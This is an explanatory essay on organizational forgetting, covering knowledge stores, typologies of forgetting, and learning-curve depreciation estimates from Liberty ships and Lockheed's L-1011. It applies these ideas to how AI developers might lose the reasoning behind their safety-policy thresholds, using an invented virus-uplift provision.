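# Organizational forgetting and how fast AI developers may lose the reasoning behind their safety policies

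## What an organization knows, where it keeps it, and what a safety policy leaves unwritten

Organizational forgetting is an organization's loss of knowledge that it once had and could use. It can be accidental, as when the one engineer who understands a machine retires, or deliberate, as when managers get rid of a practice they no longer want. Older research on production did not account for it. That research centred on the learning curve, the finding that a factory's cost per unit falls as its total past output grows. *Organizational Forgetting* (Argote, 2013) points out that the classic curve assumes knowledge accumulates and lasts indefinitely, even though people leave, records go missing, technologies become obsolete and social networks decay. Linda Argote, of Carnegie Mellon University, and other researchers have estimated how fast know-how fades in shipyards, car plants and franchises.

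The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each publish a safety policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches them. Staff write these rules based on the evidence and arguments they have at the time. The people who later apply or rewrite the rules may be different people, and those who stayed may not remember the original reasoning. No published study appears to measure how much of that reasoning survives inside an AI developer, so any estimate has to be inferred from other kinds of organization.

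### One rule and the reasons for it

A safety policy consists of provisions, each a single rule, threshold or commitment. Real provisions vary a good deal in form and precision, so an invented one is easier to work with. Suppose a developer publishes a rule that, before releasing a model, it will give a set of practical questions about growing a dangerous virus to two groups of volunteers with no laboratory training. One group may use the model, and the other may use only a search engine. If the group with the model answers more than twice as many questions correctly as the other group, the developer withholds the model until it has a filter that blocks such requests and outside testers have spent forty hours trying and failing to get past it. The doubling is the capability threshold, and the filter is the required safeguard.

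The rationale for the provision includes the danger it addresses, the alternatives its drafters rejected, and their reasons for drawing the line where they did. In the invented case, the drafters might have feared a rise in the number of people able to attempt an attack, so they tested novices and left experts out. They chose the search engine as the comparison because novices would have had one anyway. They considered a threshold of one and a half times but dropped it after a pilot in which two groups with identical tools differed by nearly that much through luck. Somebody suggested a threshold of three times, and a biologist on the staff objected that by then novices would already be getting through the hardest step. The forty hours were a guess, trimmed to fit the budget. This is also useful to record, because a later editor will then know that nobody needs to defend that number.

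Losing the text of this provision is probably the smallest risk for the developer, because copies of a published rule exist outside the company and anyone who compares two versions of the policy can spot a deletion.

The developer could also lose the skill needed to carry out the rule. A good test needs people who can recruit true novices, notice when those volunteers stop trying, and get the best performance out of the model. Otherwise, a low score may reflect a poorly run test rather than a weak model. If those people leave, their successors may run a test with the same name but get less informative results.

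A developer could also lose the rationale while keeping the text and running the test on schedule. Suppose that after two years the search-engine group seems outdated, and a new team proposes comparing each model with the developer's previous one, which seems like a routine update. If each model raises novices' scores by half over the model before it, the ratio is always 1.5 and no release reaches the threshold. Yet by the third model, novices score more than three times what they did with a search engine (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 3.4). Anyone who knew that the original worry was the total number of capable novices would object at once. A team that had only the text might well not, and no immediate failure would reveal the mistake.

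### Where the knowledge sits

*Organizational learning research* (Argote, 2011) defines organizational learning as a change in an organization's knowledge that comes from experience. Individuals generally do the learning, but on Argote's account the organization has learned only when the knowledge is held somewhere other members could reach it even if the individual left. By that standard, if only the person who wrote the provision remembers why the threshold is two, the company does not itself know the reason and can use it only while that person stays.

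Other writers are more generous and count employees' memories as part of the organization's own. James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson did so in 1991, in a definition that Fiedler and Welpe (2010), in *How do organizations remember?*, quote: organizational memory is whatever an organization has kept from its past and can still use in a decision today. Walsh and Ungson distinguished five places, or "retention bins", where such information stays:

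- individuals, with their recollections of what has happened;
- culture, meaning how members think, feel and perceive problems;
- transformations, the logic by which the organization turns what comes in into what goes out;
- structure, which reflects what the organization has learned about its environment;
- ecology, the physical layout of the workplace.

Scholars disagree on whether any of this is literally memory. Fiedler and Welpe cite Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who thought it was only a metaphor, and Sandelands and Stablein, who raised the possibility that organizations are mental entities capable of thought. The idea is usable either way, because people still draw on files, habits and colleagues for the results of events they did not live through.

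None of the five bins is specifically for written records, although office work produces so many of them. *Organizational Learning*, a 1988 research review by the sociologists Levitt and March, lists them first: documents, accounts, files, standard operating procedures and rule books. It then lists the structure of the organization, professional standards, the stories people tell and their shared sense of how things are done. Argote's textbook, also called *Organizational Learning*, which contains her chapter on forgetting, adds tools and treats the sequence of tasks and the assignment of members to tasks as places where knowledge can be kept. Combining the lists gives five knowledge stores: people, routines, documents, tools and structure. Culture falls under routines, where Levitt and March already place it. For the invented provision, the stores might look like this.

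| Knowledge store | What it might hold | How the developer could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Memories of the pilot and of the argument over the threshold | They leave, or they forget |
| Routines | The practised order of the test: recruit, split, question, score, compare with two | The team stops running it, or newcomers learn it badly |
| Documents | The published text; perhaps a memo on the pilot | Someone misplaces the memo, or nobody ever wrote it |
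| Tools | A scoring script with the number two in its code | New software replaces the script |
| Structure | Who signs off a result, and whom that person asks when in doubt | A reorganization separates the two |

The number two appears in the routines, documents and tools, but the reason for it is in some people's memories, and in a memo if there is one.

People can write down their explicit knowledge, but they have trouble putting their tacit knowledge into words, even though they can use it. A tester's ability to tell from a transcript that a volunteer has given up is tacit, and her successor will not learn it from her written instructions.

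Most of the skill of running the test is probably tacit, and people usually learn it by working alongside someone who has it. But somebody could have written down the rationale, including the pilot, the rejected thresholds and the biologist's objection, in an afternoon. If no record exists, it is probably not because the reasons were impossible to put into words.

Levitt and March give more ordinary causes. Turning experience into a record takes time and money, and a good deal goes unrecorded for that reason alone. People also sort outcomes into those that will matter for future decisions and those that will not, often without noticing. Sometimes they do it openly, as when managers declare that an exception to a rule sets no precedent. Organizations also differ in how much they write down. Those that face complex uncertainties rely on informally shared understandings more than those in simple,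 stable surroundings do, and senior managers work from ambiguous information more than junior ones, who have formal rules. Fairly senior people write AI safety policies, and they deal with a great deal of uncertainty, so if Levitt and March are right, we would expect much of the reasoning to stay in conversation.

Whether existing documents help is less clear than one might think. Fiedler and Welpe surveyed 122 people in organizations with several units, mainly in consulting, finance, cars and electrical goods in German-speaking Europe. Organizations with more standardized procedures had better memory, and codification, the practice of storing knowledge in databases that anyone in the company can use, statistically accounted for the whole association. This supports writing things down, but a single survey can't establish the direction of cause. The survey is also among the first quantitative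 tests of the idea, and Fiedler and Welpe note that Walsh and Ungson cited none. The list of stores is therefore a way of sorting rather than a well-tested theory.

Evidence on whether document systems help is mixed. Argote cites a dissertation by Kim, which found that using documents from a company's knowledge system generally improved performance, most of all for people with no other source of information and for products that did not become obsolete quickly. Haas and Hansen studied a management consulting firm and found that using such documents made performance worse, especially for experienced teams and in competitive surroundings. AI models become obsolete very quickly and their makers compete hard, so an archive of old policy memos may help an AI developer less than Kim's result alone suggests. However, neither study dealt with the reasons for rules, which can stay relevant after the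 product they first concerned is gone.

### A piano without plans

When some stores of knowledge fail, others can sometimes supply what is missing. For example, a piano maker might want to revive a model it discontinued decades ago but find that it has no design plans for it. Its staff might still be able to rebuild the model if they can find a surviving instrument, some papers at another factory and a former foreman's notebook.

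In this invented case, the knowledge has gone from the place where anyone would look for it first, but traces remain elsewhere. Some are in documents that another site happened to keep. The notebook is also a document, though it is more of a leftover from the people store, because it is one man's private record that remained after he left the job. The instrument is a store of the kind the table lists under tools, since a skilled person can take measurements from it. The firm can recover the lost knowledge, but the effort required depends on what other people kept by accident.

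Anybody can read the threshold off a safety provision, just as a craftsman can measure the surviving piano's soundboard. But the craftsman can check a rebuilt piano by playing it, because a bad reconstruction will sound bad. Someone who tries to work out afterwards why the threshold was two has no such check. Several explanations will fit the number equally well, and people tend to favour the one that suits them, so a rationale that later staff rebuild from the text may be plausible but wrong. Levitt and March describe how groups within an organization form different stories about the same experience, and how new leaders are inclined to judge past outcomes more harshly than the leaders they replaced did.

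### Rules that outlast their reasons

Levitt and March's central idea is that organizations learn by turning conclusions from past events into routines. These include forms, rules, procedures, conventions, strategies and technologies, as well as the beliefs that support or sometimes contradict them. Routines do not depend on the individuals who carry them out and can survive considerable turnover. Newcomers who learn these routines receive, in Levitt and March's phrase, "the lessons, but not the history".

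This is mostly an advantage, since nobody has to repeat the mistake to benefit from it. Levitt and March give the example of police recruits, most of whom come to act and think in ways their colleagues recognize as proper police behaviour, even where that is far from what drew them to the job. But the same process lets people follow a rule after the reason for it has been lost. In the invented case, employees who never heard of the pilot can recruit volunteers, compute the ratio and compare it with two without error.

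Levitt and March write that passing on knowledge can also fail when newcomers are too numerous for the existing members to teach, when they bring the competing norms of a well-organized profession, or when control is weak across geographic or cultural distance. In those cases even the lesson may not get through. Rapid hiring could therefore weaken a company's memory even if nobody leaves.

Remembering depends on use as well as teaching. People recall what they have done recently and often more easily than old knowledge that nobody has needed for a while. When a specific routine is part of a more general one, repetition keeps the specific one easier to recall. A developer might run the virus test for every release but discuss its purpose only when somebody proposes a change. This suggests that the rationale would fade first and be hardest to recall when an editor needs it.

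A rule doesn't necessarily weaken when people forget the reason for it. Levitt and March observe that organizational structures create advocates for routines, and that people responsible for a policy can become zealous about it. Staff who no longer know the reason for a threshold may drop it too readily, or they may insist on it in a case it was never meant to cover. Knowing the reason would let them tell a sensible amendment from a harmful one.

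A factory that forgets a useful trick has a chance to rediscover it, because defects and costs rise. Safety policies concern rare and severe events, which Levitt and March consider especially hard to learn from because there are few occurrences and because disputes over responsibility and liability confuse the conclusions people draw. A year without a catastrophe is very little evidence of whether the threshold was in the right place. Levitt and March call the resulting error superstitious learning, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something although outcomes hardly depended on what they did. One remedy they discuss is to add hypothetical histories, accounts of events that might have happened, though any error in the hypothesis carries over into the lesson. Much of the rationale for an AI safety provision is hypothetical from the start, because the people writing it are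 reasoning about an attack that has not occurred. Their successors therefore have no wreckage or accident report to consult.

Levitt and March give no figures for any of this, and they concede that relatively little is known about how experience turns into routines. Their account makes it likely that the reasons for a rule disappear before the rule does. It doesn't establish how fast a safety policy loses its rationale, or whether the loss comes from resignations, hiring that leaves the people who remember in a small minority, missing or unread records, or revisions that keep a number but drop the explanation for it.

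## Case studies of accidental and deliberate forgetting

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Cuba's government turned to tourism to earn foreign currency and brought in foreign hotel chains as partners. Some chains took over the management of existing hotels, and others formed joint ventures to run new ones. The local hotels fell well short of the service that international guests expect, so they had to learn a great deal quickly and retain it. For his doctoral thesis, *The dynamics of knowledge in international strategic alliances*, Martin de Holan (2000) followed seven of these hotels for more than two years. Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004) appear to have drawn on this fieldwork in *Remembrance of Things Past?*, where they used case studies of international alliances to examine how and why organizations forget and to build a typology of forgetting.

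The hotels made a good comparison because they had much in common. The same state-owned conglomerate was the Cuban partner in six of them, with varying foreign partners, and ran the seventh without foreign help. At the start, every hotel was new or newly reopened and had only basic skills. Ten experts ranked the hotels so that Martin de Holan could include good, average and poor performers. He and colleagues from the University of Havana held 78 interviews, mostly with managers, averaging 63 minutes. They also collected accounts and memos, and checked in as ordinary guests to watch the service.

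Interviews are an awkward way to study forgetting, because a manager can't describe something that nobody at the hotel remembers. Repeated visits help, since Martin de Holan could compare what people told him with what they had said earlier. But he chose the seven hotels for their contrasting results, so even a complete list of what they forgot would not show how often or how quickly hotels in general forget. Case studies are good at showing how knowledge is lost, but researchers need long runs of production records to measure how fast.

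Martin de Holan found that the younger hotels mostly tried to bring in and develop know-how, while the older ones tried to avoid losing it. He called the work of keeping knowledge in the organization "knowledge consolidation" and considered it an effort in its own right. In their chapter for the *Handbook of Organizational Learning and Knowledge Management* (2011), Martin de Holan and Phillips report that the organizations they studied spent much more time getting rid of unwanted knowledge and protecting what they valued than creating or transferring knowledge. They also admit that researchers on knowledge loss are "still theorizing without much evidence".

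If keeping knowledge takes that much work in a hotel, where staff use most of it every day, the reasons behind a safety provision are easier to lose. People seldom need them, and maintaining them may be nobody's job.

### Four ways to lose knowledge

The typology classifies forgetting by whether the organization meant to lose the knowledge and whether that knowledge was new or already established. *Managing Organizational Forgetting* (Martin de Holan, Phillips and Lawrence, 2004) presented the same scheme to managers under plainer names. The table gives both sets of labels, with the research paper's taken from the list in *Organizational Forgetting/Unlearning* (Fernandez, Sallan and colleagues). The last column returns to the invented provision, under which a developer withholds a model if novices using it can answer more than twice as many questions about growing a virus as novices using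 a search engine.

| What happens | Research paper | Article for managers | In the invented provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New knowledge is lost by accident | Dissipation | Failure to capture | Nobody writes down why the drafters rejected a threshold of one and a half |
| Established knowledge is lost by accident | Degradation | Memory decay | Staff gradually stop explaining why the comparison is with a search engine |
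| Established knowledge is dropped on purpose | Elimination | Unlearning | The developer retires the doubling rule |
| New knowledge is dropped on purpose | Suspension | Avoiding bad habits | A team tries comparing each model with the previous one, then decides against it |

Whether knowledge counts as "new" here depends less on its age than on how far it has become part of the organization, which Martin de Holan and Phillips call its embeddedness in the *Handbook of Organizational Learning and Knowledge Management*. A test that forty people run every month could become established within a quarter, while a reason that only two people have ever known may still count as new after three years.

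In an invented case of dissipation, a manager on loan from a foreign chain teaches a hotel's cooks to forecast breakfast numbers from the arrivals list. The method works for a month. Then she goes home, and the cooks go back to guessing. The method is lost without anyone deciding to drop it, because nobody had added it to the kitchen's instructions or taught it to new cooks.

Some knowledge is lost during the handover itself. *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting* (Easterby-Smith and Lyles, 2011) observes that people who receive knowledge from another group often have to restate it in their own terms, and lose some of it in the process. The drafters of the virus provision might argue for weeks and then pass a finished text to the testing team, who turn it into a list of steps. The testers would leave out the pilot that ruled out a lower threshold because it isn't a step, and that knowledge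 would be lost within days. Any estimate of how fast the reasons for a policy fade therefore depends on how many of them were written down or passed on to the people who run it.

Organizational knowledge can degrade even when every document survives. The glassmaker Pilkington kept its old records in boxes in a storage room. Each box had a barcode identifying who had deposited it, but nobody had recorded the contents. As Easterby-Smith and Lyles retell the case, an employee looking for a document had to know what the depositor had worked on, and the depositor might have left the company or died. They describe a similar problem with aircraft designs from before 1990, which companies generally hold on paper or microfiche. Few people can still use the original filing systems, and microfiche readers are increasingly rare.

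An AI developer could easily repeat Pilkington's mistake with digital files. Suppose the memo on the pilot is in a shared folder under the title "uplift notes v2 final". The company could truthfully tell an auditor that it had documented its reasons, but an employee who wondered why the threshold was two, and had never heard of the pilot, would not know there was anything to search for.

A more dramatic example of deliberate forgetting comes from the Hotel Lutetia in Paris. When the staff realized that the German army would requisition the building, they walled up the door to the wine cellar and hid or destroyed every copy of the wine list, hoping that the wine would survive the war. Martin de Holan and Phillips, who tell the story in the *Handbook of Organizational Learning and Knowledge Management*, describe the cellar as forgotten from an organizational point of view. The people who built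 the wall had removed the knowledge from the hotel's records and layout, but they still remembered the cellar themselves, so they could reverse the forgetting later.

Companies usually forget deliberately in ordinary circumstances, such as after an acquisition. For *Exploring the Four Modes of Organizational Forgetting Post Acquisition*, Lowrance interviewed seven people in the human resources department of a pharmaceutical firm that another company had bought. The new owner required them to unlearn parts of their old routine for evaluating employees. Company-wide technology changes, such as new software, were key to getting them to unlearn it.

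An AI developer might similarly retire the doubling rule because it has a better test, and replace the scoring script along with the text, which could be sensible. The drafters originally worried about the total number of people able to attempt an attack, however, and that worry applies equally to the new test. If the company discards the explanation along with the rule, it accidentally loses reasoning it still needs while making a deliberate change.

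Suspension is the least familiar of the four. The example in MIT Sloan Management Review is a bad habit that a company has picked up from a partner and must drop. In the virus case, the bad habit is comparing each model with its predecessor, so that a series of modest increases never reaches the threshold. Suppose a team uses this new comparison for one release, somebody multiplies the increases together, and the team goes back to comparing models with the search engine. The team should forget the practice but remember why it was abandoned. Somebody who joins two years later will probably propose the comparison again, because the published text doesn't mention the failed attempt.

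### Whether intention is the right test

Martin de Holan and Phillips sort losses by intention to draw attention to what managers did beforehand rather than how things turned out. In the *Handbook of Organizational Learning and Knowledge Management*, they add that the relationship between a loss and the intention behind it makes the loss good or bad. This seems too strong, because managers can deliberately discard something they turn out to need, and an organization can benefit from losing something by accident.

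Intentions are also hard to infer from a revised document. An editor who deliberately cuts two explanatory paragraphs to shorten a policy probably doesn't mean for the company to forget the reasoning in them. Somebody outside the company can't tell from the two versions whether the explanation is still recorded in an internal file.

Fernandez and Sune (2009), in *Organizational forgetting and its causes*, used two cases in higher education to identify causes of forgetting. An organization that introduces an innovation itself means to abandon the knowledge that the innovation replaces, but the loss is unintentional when somebody outside imposes the change. Written knowledge can also go out of date, or the organization can lose the place where it was stored. Unwritten knowledge disappears when the people who hold it leave, or when nobody uses it often enough. Lowrance also found that the frequency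 of a routine affected forgetting, but this is slight support because the study had only seven interviewees, all in one department.

Imposed change could cause AI developers to forget the reasoning behind their safety policies. If a new law prescribed a standard virus test, a developer might adopt it in place of its own and stop discussing the reasoning behind its old threshold. This could happen without any resignations or lost files. The developer might end up with a safer test but know less about why any particular threshold makes sense.

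These studies are small and do not build on one another much. *Organizational forgetting Part I*, a systematic review by Mariano, Casey and Olivera (2020), found the literature fragmented, with researchers in separate fields using different methods. Some study the depreciation of knowledge, others its loss, and others unlearning. The review grouped the influences on forgetting into four clusters, which concern individuals, processes, tools and the organizational context. An AI developer can use these clusters to decide where to look for losses, but not to predict whether resignations or bad filing will do more damage, because the case studies don't compare the effects of different causes.

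### Why some forgetting helps

Easterby-Smith and Lyles think management scholars have judged forgetting too harshly. They use "forgetting" for losses that an organization has not necessarily planned and "unlearning" for deliberate ones, so they are defending losses that the typology would mostly count as accidental.

Companies often maintain systems that no longer serve their strategy, and people who have forgotten the old principles find it easier to question those systems. A company that stops relying on its old methods may also develop something radically new. When one unit takes over a practice from another, tolerating forgetting lets staff adapt the practice to local needs. Easterby-Smith and Lyles also warn that managers who focus on preserving what senior employees know can undermine the use of newcomers' ideas.

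They even see some value in forgetting failures. They cite Winston Churchill, who in 1940 turned the British public's attention from a disastrous defeat in France to the escape of some 300,000 soldiers from Dunkirk. A company may also need to put a bad episode behind it before its staff can feel confident about the future.

Some of this applies to AI safety policies. The forty hours of outside testing were a guess to begin with, and a newcomer with no attachment to them might ask what they achieve and replace them with something better. AI models change quickly enough that a threshold can stop being useful, and the people who fought for it may be the last to notice.

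However, the same newcomer might be just as willing to replace the threshold of two, which the drafters did have good reasons for. The two numbers look equally arbitrary from the text alone. Forgetting helps an organization when the lost knowledge is out of date, but somebody needs to know the original reason to judge that. Easterby-Smith and Lyles concede that managers find forgetting and its consequences hard to control, and that researchers know little about how firms tell the experiences worth keeping from those worth forgetting. Their article argues from existing literature, presents no new measurements, and mostly concerns the competitiveness of companies.

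They write that organizations may forget "the reasons for establishing particular systems and routines", and they treat this as separate from forgetting the routines themselves. They say it can happen because the people who championed a practice have left or have lost their influence at the top. A biologist who argued for an AI developer's threshold of two might stay at the company for a decade, and so count as retained in turnover statistics, but no longer attend the meetings where managers revise the policy.

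The other observation is that senior managers often move to new responsibilities before anyone has examined their mistakes, and they may prefer that nobody does. If a developer set a threshold badly, the people best placed to explain the error might prefer not to revisit it. Easterby-Smith and Lyles nonetheless recommend rotating staff regularly to encourage forgetting, since memory depends on the setting in which events took place. A company that moves people between teams for other reasons would unintentionally get the same effect.

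### Losses that officials know about and accept

Scholars of public administration call a government body's loss of its own past experience "institutional amnesia". Governments are a useful comparison for AI developers because officials, like the staff who apply a safety policy, often must carry out rules that other people wrote. Officials are also usually told to keep records, so their losses are harder to blame on a failure to consider the problem.

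*Tolerated Organizational Forgetting in the U.S. Air Force* (Lee, 2024) examines why parts of the Air Force put up with losing knowledge despite directives to preserve it and available remedies. Daniel Lee, who worked for the Air Force, interviewed 26 mid-level and senior civilian employees from eight of its strategic-level organizations. He argues that the organization tolerates much of the loss, meaning that people know about it and let it continue, and that this differs from both accidental and intentional forgetting.

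His interviews pointed to four causes. Staff ranked preserving knowledge below their other tasks. They had become used to losing it, and nobody held them accountable for the loss. Their organizations focused on near-term objectives and thought too little about what they would need later. Finally, many working processes were not written down, which weakened governance and left people to improvise.

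At the invented developer, the head of policy might know that only two people remember the pilot and that one of them leaves on Friday. She means to talk with him for an hour, but a model is due for release in three weeks and she never does. This is tolerated forgetting, which falls between the typology's accidental and deliberate losses. She didn't choose to lose the knowledge, but she knew it was about to be lost and could easily have prevented it. Tolerated forgetting may account for a good deal of what companies later describe as accidents.

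Lee interviewed his own colleagues, so he may have heard franker answers than an outsider would, but he may also have shared some of their assumptions. The causes he reports are those his interviewees perceived, and 26 interviews can't establish how much knowledge each cause destroyed. It should worry AI developers that Air Force staff lost knowledge despite written policies on keeping it. A line in a safety policy that requires staff to record their reasons would therefore be weak evidence that they do so, particularly in a company working towards its next release.

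### Reorganization and the memories nobody mentions

A reorganization can make people stop passing on what they know even when they all keep their jobs. Foroughi and Al-Amoudi (2020), in *Collective forgetting in a changing organization*, studied a roughly twenty-year-old children's charity with about a hundred employees in a large British city. Its managers had changed it extensively to make its work more professional and secure regular public funding. They did not intend to interfere with anyone's memories. Hamid Foroughi joined as a volunteer in January 2012, went daily for six months and occasionally for another six, and held 28 formal interviews. Only nine staff had been there for more than five years, and he interviewed seven of them.

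The researchers found that staff had almost stopped mentioning events the charity had once celebrated. In their account, some memories became "unusable" because employees had taken up new kinds of work where their old experience helped little. Others became "uprooted" because the groups in which people used to tell the stories had broken up or changed beyond recognition. Foroughi and Al-Amoudi base this on the work of the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs, who held that people recall the past by taking the point of view of a group that shares it. Someone who has lost the group may still have the memory but find it hard to recall, and has nobody to tell it to.

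Both processes could cause a developer to forget the reasons for a safety provision even if the danger its drafters had in mind stayed the same. If the developer replaced its volunteers with an automated test, the testers would stop telling stories about novices who gave up halfway, because those stories would no longer help anyone do their job. If a reorganization put the biologist and the testers on different teams, they might go for years without discussing the threshold.

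The charity is a single case, and the researchers chose it partly because its age and modest size suited a study of remembering. They can't separate the effects of the reorganization from those of having so few long-serving staff. But they did find memories that a count of departures would have missed. Foroughi and Al-Amoudi call these memories silent, since individuals could still recover them in the right conditions, and they wonder whether a patient and interested listener had briefly supplied those conditions. If so, an AI developer could recover some of its missing reasons by interviewing the people who drafted a provision, as long as they still work there or are willing to talk.

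## Production records: how fast measured know-how depreciates

Researchers have studied how quickly organizations forget by looking at manufacturers, because factories record how many units they build each month and how many hours of labour go into them. If a shipyard needs more hours to build a ship than it needed for the same design a year earlier, it may have forgotten something, and the size of the increase suggests roughly how much. Most of the dispute in this research is about what else could have added the hours.

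### The learning curve, with and without forgetting

In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that the labour and materials needed for an aircraft fell as the factory built more of them. His estimates led engineers to adopt a rule of thumb that each doubling of a factory's total output cuts the inputs for one unit by 20%. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, gives the formula that economists now use, which in plain notation is:

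hours per unit = A × E^b

E is experience, which the classic version measures as the number of units the factory has ever built. A is the number of hours the first unit takes, and b is a negative number that sets how steep the curve is. Doubling E multiplies the hours by 2^b, so if hours fall 20% per doubling, b is about −0.32. At that rate, if the first boat takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512. Real rates vary widely, even between similar products and processes, according to a review of more than 200 studies cited in *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013).

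In this formula, a boat from ten years ago counts for as much as one from last week. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990). They replaced total output with a stock of knowledge, K, that shrinks every period and grows with new production:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here q(t) is the output of period t, and λ is the persistence rate, the share of the previous period's stock that carries over into this one. K equals total output to date if λ is 1, as in the classic curve, and only the latest period's output if λ is 0.

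An invented boatyard with a λ of 0.75 a month builds ten boats a month for four months, then two a month for another four when orders fall. Its stock of experience is 10 after the first month, 0.75 × 10 + 10 = 17.5 after the second, and about 27 after the fourth. From then on, the yard loses a quarter of its stock each month and adds only two boats' worth of experience. By the end of the eighth month the stock is about 14, although the yard has built 48 boats.

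The two versions of the curve now predict opposite changes in the hours needed to build a boat. Suppose a boat takes 1,000 hours when the yard has a stock of ten, and each doubling of the stock cuts this by 20%. If the yard forgets nothing, the hours per boat fall from 640 after four months to 604 after eight. If λ is 0.75, they rise from about 723 to 895 over the same period.

Under the forgetting model, even a yard that keeps building at the same rate will eventually stop improving. At ten boats a month, its stock of experience can't rise above 40 boats' worth, because at that level the yard loses as much experience each month as it gains.

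For a monthly λ, the share of the stock left after a year without new production is λ^12, and the half-life in months is ln 0.5 ÷ ln λ. A λ of 0.75 a month leaves 3.2% after a year, with a half-life of about 2.4 months. A λ of 0.96 a month leaves 61%, with a half-life of about 17 months. The period also matters, since a λ of 0.96 a week would leave only 12% after a year.

λ estimates how much an old unit of output still helps with today's work, so none of this measures what workers remember. λ can fall even if every worker has a perfect memory, for instance because the factory has changed its methods and the old skills no longer apply.

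### Why researchers need uneven output

Forgetting is hard to detect in the records of a factory that runs at a steady pace. It makes the stock of know-how grow more slowly than total output, but a steeper learning curve would make up the difference, so faster learning with forgetting looks much like slower learning without it. Benkard points out that the same records might fit either a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting.

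Steady growth doesn't help estimate λ either. If output rises by the same percentage every month, then for any λ the stock soon settles at a fixed fraction of total output, and the constant A absorbs that fraction.

Researchers therefore look for a slump, preferably with a recovery after it. In the invented yard, hours per boat rise while total output is still going up, which the classic curve can't produce. Military contractors typically build a fixed number of near-identical planes on a smooth schedule, which may be why the classic curve fitted so well in older studies of military aircraft.

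This makes forgetting hard to isolate, because the factories whose records can show it are mostly in some kind of trouble, and other things are probably going wrong there too.

### Liberty ships

The best-known records come from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built during the Second World War. Bongers (2017), in *Learning and Forgetting in the Jet Fighter Aircraft Industry*, reports that 16 yards built more than 2,500 ships to a single design. An early study of ten yards found that the labour needed to build one ship fell by 55% between December 1941 and December 1944. Economists have studied these ships for decades because few industries have repeated the same complicated job so many times in so many places.

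Argote, Beckman and Epple used data from 13 of the yards. They related each yard's output to its labour, its stock of knowledge and a stand-in for its capital equipment, and estimated that the stock of knowledge lost 25% of its value every month. This is the λ of 0.75 in the boatyard example. At that rate, only 3.2% of the knowledge a yard had in January would be left the following January. Benkard gives a range of 0.75 to 0.85 for this study and a later one on franchises. Even at 0.85, half the knowledge would be gone in a little over four months, and only 14% would be left after a year.

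Argote and her colleagues tested whether turnover explained such a loss by adding the rates at which shipyard workers joined and left to their equation. Neither rate had a significant effect on productivity. This is evidence against the simplest account of forgetting, in which knowledge is lost when experienced workers leave and novices replace them. But it is weak evidence that departures don't matter, because a foreman and a new hire count equally in a separation rate. Studies designed to isolate turnover can test its effect much better.

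Peter Thompson then went to the National Archives for better records. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001), he showed that new data on capital investment change the estimates of learning in the yards, and that part of the rise in productivity came from lower quality. *The Persistence of Learning and Acquisition Strategies* (Watkins, 2001) reports that a pre-publication version of that work attributed 50% of the gains to capital improvements, 44% to learning and 5% to relaxed quality standards. The yards had kept spending heavily on new capacity through the first two years of production, and the proxy for capital that Argote and her colleagues used had missed much of this.

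Missing equipment data could easily make a yard seem to have forgotten what it learned when it hasn't. Suppose a yard installs a large crane in its second year and its ships then take fewer hours to build. The crane also lets the yard build more ships, so an equation that leaves out the crane will probably attribute the improvement to high recent output. Experience from ships built before the crane will then seem to have helped very little.

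Thompson returned to forgetting six years later in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007). He again used archival data, which allowed him to control for changes in the mix of ships that the yards were building. This control matters because a yard that turns to an unfamiliar type of ship will be slow at first, even if it has forgotten nothing about the old type. He estimated a far smaller rate of forgetting than earlier studies had, and concluded that it may well be zero.

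Thompson studied the same wartime programme with fuller records, and the original figure of a 97% loss a year did not hold up. The result may be zero, though that doesn't prove that the yards remembered everything. People still cite the 97% figure as a striking fact about organizations, but it probably mostly reflects cranes and changing orders.

### Lockheed's L-1011

The aircraft evidence is harder to dismiss. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984 and lost several billion dollars on them. Because the market was so unstable, yearly output ranged from 4 to 42 planes. Benkard obtained Lockheed's records of the direct labour hours spent on each plane, which were complete for 238 of them.

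At first the hours followed a normal learning curve. Plane 112, in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that, the hours per plane rose to a second peak at plane 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980.

The classic curve fits the first 112 planes well, with hours falling by 30% for each doubling of cumulative output, but it fits the full run badly. Even after Benkard adjusted for the speed of the production line, it left about a third of the variation in hours unexplained. Adding forgetting reduced this to about 9%. His preferred estimate of the persistence rate is 0.96 a month, and his other versions gave rates between 0.946 and 0.954. At these rates, between 51% and 61% of experience survived a year.

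Cause and effect could have run the other way, since Lockheed might have built fewer planes when it knew they would be expensive. To account for this, he predicted output and experience from outside conditions that affected the company, such as world GDP and the prices of oil and aluminium, and used those predictions in his estimates.

In 1978 Lockheed also introduced the -500, a version with a shorter fuselage, fewer doors and a different galley and cargo layout. Benkard estimated that about 70% of experience carried over between the -500 and the older models, so building ten planes of one type helped with the other as much as building seven of that other type. This was lower than he expected for two similar planes on the same line. The estimate implies that the first -500 took about 25% more labour than another plane of the original type would have. When he assumed complete carry-over instead,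 his estimate of persistence fell from 0.96 to 0.952, which implies faster forgetting.

Benkard attributes the forgetting largely to staffing. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell, and often couldn't get the same people back when orders recovered. Its union contract gave senior workers the right to move into better jobs as they opened up and to displace junior colleagues during layoffs. One vacancy could set off as many as ten moves, so even workers who stayed with the company often had to learn new jobs. However, Benkard had no data on who did what, so he can't say how much of the loss came from departures, from these internal moves, or from workers getting out of practice at tasks they seldom repeated when production was slow.

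If Benkard is right, building planes faster reduces forgetting because people have less time to forget between one plane and the next. His model implies that Lockheed would have used about 15% fewer hours per plane if it had built a single model at 40 a year.

He tested several rival explanations. Workers went on strike in the last three months of 1977, but Lockheed was building few planes at the time, and the second peak in hours came more than two years later. The company also does not seem to have been keeping idle workers on the payroll, since hours per plane would then have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when it was high.

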